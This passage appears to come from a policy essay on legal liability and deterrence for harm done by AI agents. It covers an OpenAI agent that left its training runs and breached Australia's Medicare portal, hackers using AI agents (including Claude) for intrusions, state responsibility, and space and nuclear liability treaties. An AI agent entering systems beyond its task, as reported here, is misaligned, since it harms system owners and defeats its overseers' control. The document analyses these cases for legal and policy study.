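OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing earlier runs after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw the message nearly 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September and said that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health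 portal* (2026).

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said OpenAI now monitored training in real time and had reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. OpenAI could change its practice quickly under public pressure, although nobody had made it pay anything.

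Australia is in a better position than the European regulators were with Clearview. OpenAI has many Australian customers, so it has revenue there to protect. The harm also happened in Australia, where courts can generally hear claims over local damage and would probably apply local law.

The main difficulty is proving the claim itself. One possible charge is unauthorised access to restricted data, which is a federal crime. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), thinks such offences fit AI agents poorly, because prosecutors would need to prove knowledge or intention on the part of a person or the company. LASST faces much the same difficulty in its Californian lawsuit over Hugging Face.

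Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute anyway. Federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government, which was the victim, could have filed a report itself.

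The government could also sue for the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the portal. US hacking law lets foreign governments sue in American courts over losses of at least $5,000, but they too would have to show that the access was intentional. A negligence claim in Australia would avoid that problem. The damages would probably be small, since Albanese himself called the direct effects minor, and they would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. (A claim by Australia against the United States would raise separate questions of international law.)

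In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company fails to take reasonable steps and its model then does harm. Under that offence, prosecutors would need evidence of the precautions OpenAI took, which is easier to find than evidence of what its staff knew about one agent.

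These are plans, and the government does not expect to introduce its bill until 2027. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they currently decide for themselves whether to tell victims about a breach. Both said they would welcome a legal duty.

A reporting duty needs careful design, because the developer may be the only one who knows about the breach. Suppose the penalty for a breach is $50 million and the authorities have a 10% chance of finding it on their own. A developer then faces an expected penalty of $5 million if it stays silent and a certain penalty of $50 million if it reports. If the law cuts the penalty to $5 million for a prompt report and adds $100 million for concealment, the expected penalty for silence rises to $15 million and reporting becomes cheaper. According to HeadTopics,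 the Australian plan is expected to give some protection to companies that report promptly.

### When a developer would rather leave

Moving a headquarters abroad, which opponents of liability often warn developers will do, achieves little unless the developer also gives up the market it left. If it keeps selling to French families, for example, French courts can still hear their claims and apply French law, and the developer still has French revenue to lose.

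Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in a country before the cost of complying with its liability and safety rules. The developer will stay if those rules cost it $80 million a year in precautions and expected damages, but leave if they cost $250 million. Countries with large markets can therefore impose more costly rules than countries with small ones without driving developers out. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check, which evidently cost it less than losing Italy.

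Small countries can gain some of the influence of a large one by adopting a common standard. If a safety test costs $60 million and a developer earns $50 million in each of three small countries, the developer would leave a country that was the only one to require the test. If all three required it and recognised the same result, the developer would pay for the test because leaving would mean losing $150 million. Conflicting rules make leaving more attractive.

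A developer can also leave a market only in part. In July 2024 Meta said that it would withhold a model that handled images and text from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. If one country required a month-long test, a developer could release its model elsewhere immediately and in that country a month later. The test would make the country's residents safer from the product's defects, but it would not slow the race.

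Relocation is a more serious problem for rules on development. A developer could move risky tests to a country that does not regulate them and still sell the finished model everywhere. The AI Act focuses on models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not reach an unreleased model in a foreign laboratory. Moving is expensive for companies that depend on particular data centres and specialist staff, but governments compete for their investment. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that Australia wants AI companies to build data centres there while it considers criminal penalties for some of their failures.

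Some companies would lose less by leaving many foreign markets than by obeying an order. Clearview told the UK's courts that an order to delete its data could end its business, so no foreign market is worth enough to make it comply. A company that leaves a country may still harm people there. Clearview can copy Europeans' photographs without any European customers, and OpenAI's agent could have entered the Medicare portal even if OpenAI had never sold anything in Australia. A country that drives such a company out may therefore remain exposed to the same harm after losing the assets that would have paid for it.

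## Deterring criminal groups and states

Clearview at least has a known address, executives and customers. A criminal who attacks companies through rented or hijacked servers may have none of these. The victims then have nobody to sue, and deterrence depends mostly on whether the police can find the criminal.

### Why the chance of being caught matters more than the sentence

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from the evidence that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In a simple model of crime, by contrast, doubling the chance of punishment should deter as much as doubling its severity, because an offender compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the product of the two.

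Nagin relies on five studies that he finds convincing. Federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, began seeking much longer sentences for felons who used guns, but this had no apparent effect on gun crime. Two studies of young people who reached the age at which adult courts could punish them found no clear drop in offending. Helland and Tabarrok, who also studied small aircraft, found that California's "three strikes" law had a moderate effect. Arrests were about 20% lower among people who risked 25 years or more for another serious offence, but the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

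The fifth study was a randomised experiment with people who had not paid court fines. The threat of a short jail term, imminent and nearly certain, made many of them pay. Nagin infers that the penalty need not be harsh but must be unpleasant enough to matter.

One possible reason long sentences add so little is that offenders are impatient. If an offender discounts the future at 10% a year, the rate used earlier for companies, a twenty-year sentence weighs only about 39% more than a ten-year one, whereas doubling the chance of capture doubles the expected penalty. Nagin suggests another reason. People can lose their jobs and the respect of family and friends just by being arrested, and offenders who are never identified avoid those losses.

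A 2024 NSI review ranks the likelihood of punishment first for deterrence, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, partly because researchers have trouble measuring it. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary crime in the United States. Professional hackers may weigh risks more carefully than car thieves, but they also have better ways to avoid arrest.

### Criminals with AI agents

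In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, reported on a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents for most of the work. According to Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, the agents tried more than 1,200 websites from 25 September and got into over 100. The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. Fagerland estimated the cost at roughly $5,000 in AI credits, or $50 per break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that this figure is unconfirmed. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any.

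Attacks are harder to deter when they cost less to carry out. Suppose a hacker earns $1,000 from each of 100 break-ins and would pay $1 million to avoid the prison sentence that a conviction would likely bring. If each break-in costs $800 in wages for human helpers, the profit is $20,000, and a 2% chance of prison is enough to deter the hacker. If each break-in costs $50, the profit is $95,000, and the chance has to be 9.5%. Doubling a ten-year sentence would lower the required chance only to about 7%.

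Other attackers have kept going after investigators discovered their attacks. Таралеж's *Хакер използва AI, за да проникне в десетки организации за пет дни*, citing Forbes, describes a September campaign that reached at least 30 websites in five days. Investigators at Gambit Security found data from at least 618,000 credit cards on the attacker's servers. The internet company Cloudflare began shutting down connected servers, but the attackers soon set up new ones. Nobody had identified the person responsible, and the attacks appeared to be continuing.

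AI can also draw amateurs into hacking, and they are easier to catch. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a man whom researchers identified from his own CV, which he had left among his files. He appeared to be working from Addis Ababa, and there was no sign that he had made any money. But identifying him did not put him within reach of a court in his victims' countries.

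An AI developer can close a criminal's account much faster than police can arrest anyone. This penalty may also be fairly likely, but it is mild, because a banned user can open another account or switch to an open model that no company supervises. Making developers liable for misuse gives them a reason to look for criminal users, but it does not make those users any more likely to go to prison.

### What indictments, sanctions and extradition achieve

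Prosecutors can indict, or formally charge, a suspect who is not in custody. In *Cyberattack Attribution and International Law*, Eichensehr describes how US prosecutors indicted two men linked to China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, on charges of hacking companies, dissidents and researchers for a decade. China and Russia do not extradite their own citizens, so suspects there usually face trial abroad only if they travel.

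Some suspects do travel and are arrested abroad. Police in the Maldives detained Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit card data, in 2014 and handed him to US agents. Belgium arrested Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aviation secrets, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States. US courts sentenced Seleznev to 27 years in prison and Xu to 20. Both went home in prisoner exchanges in 2024. An indictment therefore restricts where suspects can safely go, but a government that values them may be able to get them released early.

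Some evidence suggests that public accusations can also restrain a state. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing commercial secrets, and it has not brought any of them to trial. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, found that intrusions by China-based groups fell noticeably from the middle of 2014. In September 2015, after Washington had threatened sanctions, the two countries' presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies.

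FireEye named several possible causes of the decline, including reforms inside the Chinese military. Its figures covered only intrusions it could see, so hackers who had become better at hiding would have looked as if they had stopped. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

Sanctions freeze a person's assets and forbid others to do business with them. For a gang that encrypts victims' files and demands a ransom, losing payments may matter more than having its assets frozen. After the United States sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019, American victims could no longer lawfully pay it. The security company Mandiant reported that hackers linked to the group then switched to other gangs' ransomware, apparently so that victims would not know whom they were paying.

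Sanctions have done more when combined with direct disruption. In February 2024 police from several countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the largest ransomware group, and in May they named its leader, whom the United States indicted and sanctioned. Britain's National Crime Agency said the number of active LockBit affiliates, the criminals who carried out attacks with its software, fell from 194 to 69. The research company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments worldwide fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Part of that fall may be because victims had better backups and were less willing to pay, and some LockBit affiliates joined other groups.

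A criminal group's home government can raise the chance of punishment more than any foreign court. In January 2022, Russia arrested 14 alleged members of the REvil ransomware group at the request of the United States. That cooperation largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It would require a country that refuses to extradite its own citizen to refer the case to its prosecutors if asked, but a government that protects its hackers could still decide that the evidence is too weak.

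### The four steps of state responsibility

If the hackers work for a government, the victim's state can bring a claim against that government under international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the basic rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary international law, which binds states because they follow it out of legal obligation.

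Suppose intelligence officers in one country use AI agents to shut down a hospital's computers in another. The injured state has to work through four steps.

The officers belong to an organ of the state, so their acts in an official capacity count as the state's own, even if they disobeyed orders. A private group's acts count as the state's only in certain cases, such as when the state instructed, directed or controlled the group, or later adopted the acts as its own.

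The test for control is strict. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the contra rebels. But it did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that the US government had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A government that gives a hacking group money and shelter may escape responsibility for the same reason.

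In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) separate this legal step from technical attribution, which traces the servers and methods, and political attribution, which is a public accusation. They warn that AI can obscure the human decisions on which legal attribution depends. This should matter little when an intelligence agency runs the AI agents, because a state cannot escape responsibility by showing that its officers' tools did more than the officers intended. It matters more when a state tells a contractor only to map a network and the contractor's agents shut the network down, because the state can then argue that the attack was outside the operation it controlled.

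The act must breach an obligation that binds the state under international law. Breaking the victim's criminal law is not enough. Shutting down a hospital would probably qualify, but governments disagree about an intrusion that only copies data. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state violates sovereignty. Terry (2024) notes in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* that some states reject this view when the spying does no damage. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to cyber law, also reject it in such cases. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09* explains that there is also disagreement about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind other rules.

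A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and make full reparation. It may have to restore what it damaged, compensate for financial losses (including proven lost profits), and give satisfaction, such as an apology. The articles do not provide for punitive damages. If a state carries out ten attacks that each do $10 million of harm, and its victims can prove only one, it owes $10 million for $100 million of harm. The damages multiplier described earlier would correct for the nine unproven attacks.

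*Countermeasures.* If the state refuses to comply, the victim may temporarily stop performing an obligation it owes that state, in order to bring about compliance rather than punish it. For example, it might suspend landing rights that a treaty guarantees to the other state's airlines. The victim must normally ask for compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measure must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end once the other state complies.

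A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks international law itself, so states hesitate to take them when they are unsure who carried out an attack. Chen and colleagues stress that a political accusation alone does not justify countermeasures. Expelling diplomats and refusing visas are lawful even without proof of responsibility, so governments can use these measures when their evidence is good enough to act on but too secret to show.

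### A state's duty to control private actors

A state can also break international law by failing to make reasonable efforts to stop private people from harming other countries. Lawyers call this the duty of due diligence. A state that makes those efforts has not breached the duty, even if the harm still occurs.

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania must have known about them because it kept a close watch on the channel. The court held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, because a state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

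The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned a private company whose metal smelter in British Columbia gave off fumes that damaged crops and trees across the border in the United States. In 1938 the tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000, on top of $350,000 it had already agreed to pay for earlier damage, and in 1941 it set limits on the smelter's operation. The tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. But Canada had agreed by treaty to let the tribunal decide, so the case is weaker support for a claim against a state that refuses to go before a tribunal.

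Hackers are harder to monitor than a smelter's emissions, and they can move to servers in another country within minutes. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have doubted that due diligence is a separate binding rule for states in cyberspace. UN members have endorsed a voluntary version, under which states should not knowingly allow cyberattacks from their territory. Breaking this political commitment does not by itself give the victim a right to compensation.

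### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had roughly 30 targets and succeeded against a handful. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports up to four successful intrusions, some of which yielded sensitive information. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and victims.

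Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to The Strategist's *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025). Mint reports that Anthropic based this on the hackers' digital infrastructure and other clues, and that China has denied involvement in hacking campaigns. Anthropic's report does not name a Chinese agency or publish the evidence that links the group to one.

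That may be enough for a government to warn potential victims, but not for a legal claim. "State-sponsored" could describe serving intelligence officers, whose acts would legally count as China's, or contractors who sell stolen data to an agency. If they were contractors, the injured state would need proof that China instructed or controlled them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If those people were acting for China, the campaign was China's act despite Claude's role.

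The injured state would then have to show a breach of international law. The African Union's view is that every successful intrusion into a foreign computer is a breach if a state was behind it. Under the narrower view, stealing information without damaging the computers might not be a breach.

A government might still spy even if it knew it would have to pay compensation. Suppose a stolen chip design saves the country's industry $5 billion, while the company that lost the design can prove only $200 million in losses. After paying for the proven loss, the state would still gain $4.8 billion. The articles would also require it to stop, and perhaps to return what it took, but its industry could still use what it had learned from the design.

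If China was not behind the campaign, an injured state could still ask whether China knew about the hackers and did nothing. China could answer that it learned of the campaign from Anthropic's announcement. The United States might have the same duty to act if the hackers used Claude on American servers to attack other countries, but it could point out that Anthropic acted within days.

The disclosure did not stop states from trying to use commercial models. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted several malicious uses of Claude over the previous eight months, including a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). These cases do not show how many other groups gave up, since Anthropic can report only activity it detects.

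### A private agent in a foreign government's systems

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent is a harder case. Nobody has suggested that the US government ordered it. OpenAI is not a state organ, was not exercising government powers, and was acting for its own purposes. On those facts, the breach was not an act of the United States.

OpenAI's conduct would be attributable to the United States if a US agency had hired the company to enter foreign networks and had directed the operation. A general contract to supply software to the government would not be enough. Defending the company in public would not be enough either, because a state adopts a company's act only if it acknowledges the conduct as its own.

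Australia could argue instead that the United States had failed to supervise a dangerous activity. It would need to show what the US government knew or should have known, and what that government could reasonably have done. This would have been difficult in June 2026, because the attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face were not yet public.

The same claim would be stronger after a second breach. By the end of September 2026 the US government knew that agents could leave their tests and enter other people's systems. It could have required developers to isolate such tests or report failures. International law does not specify exactly which precautions are enough, so the United States might reply that voluntary commitments and its existing hacking laws were a reasonable effort.

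Australia would also have to show serious injury, which *Trail Smelter* required and the Medicare breach does not seem to have caused. A foreign government in this position can neither attribute the breach to the home state nor easily prove that the home state was careless. It can pursue the company, but would face the difficulties described earlier.

### Treaties that require payment without proof of fault

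Governments have closed this gap for a few dangerous activities. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if it took every precaution. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. The state must pay even when a private company owns the object.

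In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up, and claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union under the convention and general international law. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability.

Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, and there was little doubt about whose satellite it was. Canada still waited three years and recovered only about a fifth of its costs. If talks fail, the convention lets either side ask for a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

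The two main nuclear liability conventions, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the plant's operator liable for an accident instead of the state. The operator must pay even if it was not careless, and it must carry insurance. Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, and the other members enforce the judgments. In return, countries may limit how much an operator owes, but since 2022 the limit under the Paris system has had to be at least €700 million.

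| | Ordinary state responsibility | Space convention | Nuclear conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state that broke its obligation | The launching state | The plant's operator |
| What the victim must prove | Attribution, breach and injury | That the space object caused the damage | That the nuclear accident caused the damage |
| Limit on payment | None | None | Usually a fixed sum |
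| Who decides | A court or tribunal, if both states consent | Diplomats, then a commission whose decision may not bind | Normally the courts where the accident happened |

Neither system helps against a state that stays outside it. The Soviet Union belonged to none of the nuclear liability conventions in 1986, when the Chernobyl disaster spread fallout across Europe. Several governments compensated their own farmers, but none pursued a formal claim against the Soviet Union.

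An AI treaty modeled on space law would give home states a financial reason to supervise developers. Suppose a country's AI agents do $500 million of harm abroad each year, and inspections costing $100 million would halve it. If foreign victims now recover 2% of their losses from the home state, the inspections would save that state only $5 million. If it had to pay in full, they would save it $250 million. If it paid about a fifth, the share of its costs that Canada recovered, they would save it about $50 million, which is still less than they cost.

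States respond to such liability. The United States requires companies that launch rockets to have a licence and to insure against third-party claims, up to $500 million. This insurance protects the Treasury as well as people on the ground.

Space and nuclear accidents are also easier to trace than most AI harm. Governments register satellites, and reactors are in known locations. An AI agent might use a model trained in one country, altered in another and run from a third. A treaty would have to specify which of those countries counts as the equivalent of the launching state. Making the developer's home state pay for harm from every later use would be simple, but it would leave the country where the attacker lives with no financial reason to act.

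### Immunity and the lack of a compulsory court

Victims can seldom avoid these problems by suing a foreign government in their own country's courts. State immunity generally bars one country's courts from judging another country's official acts. Most countries make exceptions for commercial dealings and for some injuries on their own territory, but hacking from abroad fits these poorly.

In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man living in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls. A US appeals court dismissed his case because the injury exception to state immunity covers only wrongs that take place entirely in the United States, and Ethiopia had planned and directed this one from abroad. In 2022, however, an English court let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones in London. A state's immunity from such suits therefore depends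 partly on where the victim lives.

A victim who overcomes immunity from suit may still collect nothing, because separate rules protect embassies, military property and most central bank funds. In March 2025 a federal judge in Missouri ordered China to pay the state about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment during the coronavirus pandemic. China, which had not defended the case, rejected the judgment, so Missouri had to look for Chinese commercial property that an American court could lawfully seize.

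Governments can sue one another at the International Court of Justice, but only if both consent. Some accept the court's jurisdiction in advance, and some treaties provide for it in particular disputes. China and Russia have not accepted its jurisdiction in general, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance after Nicaragua sued it. When the court ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Nicaragua later dropped its claim. Albania did not agree to pay for the Corfu Channel deaths until 1992, 43 years after the court set the amount.

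Small countries can sometimes get more from negotiation than from a court, as Canada did over Cosmos 954. A powerful state may also pay to protect its reputation or to keep the right to make similar claims itself. These reasons are weaker in an AI race, where a government may think that admitting a breach would reveal its methods or help a rival.

### Proposals for an AI liability regime and the US–China talks

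The most developed model for an international AI regime is a set of principles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2006 on compensation for hazardous activities that cause harm across borders. Each state would ensure prompt and adequate payment, make operators liable without proof of fault, and require them to hold insurance. Industry funds and the state would help if the money ran out. The principles were not written for AI and are not binding. They cover only harm that activities cause through their physical consequences, so they might apply to an AI agent that caused an explosion at a foreign chemical plant, but probably not to one that wiped a database.

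In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states compensate victims when an autonomous weapon seriously violates the laws of war, even if no commander intended the violation. Victims could be compensated without anyone being found guilty, much as the Space Liability Convention allows compensation without proof that an engineer was careless. They would still need a court or other forum with jurisdiction over the state.

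The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, goes less far. It requires its members to provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights, but it leaves the form of those remedies to national law and exempts activities that protect national security. It creates no international fund or rule of strict liability.

Any AI treaty would also need the United States and China, which agreed to talk about AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026. Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November.

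As reported, the agreement sets up a communication channel but does not create a duty to compensate victims or a tribunal to hear claims. The channel could still help if an American company's AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network. Washington could quickly explain what had happened and help stop the intrusion before Beijing treated it as an attack by the US government. That would work only if the company had noticed the breach and promptly told its own government.
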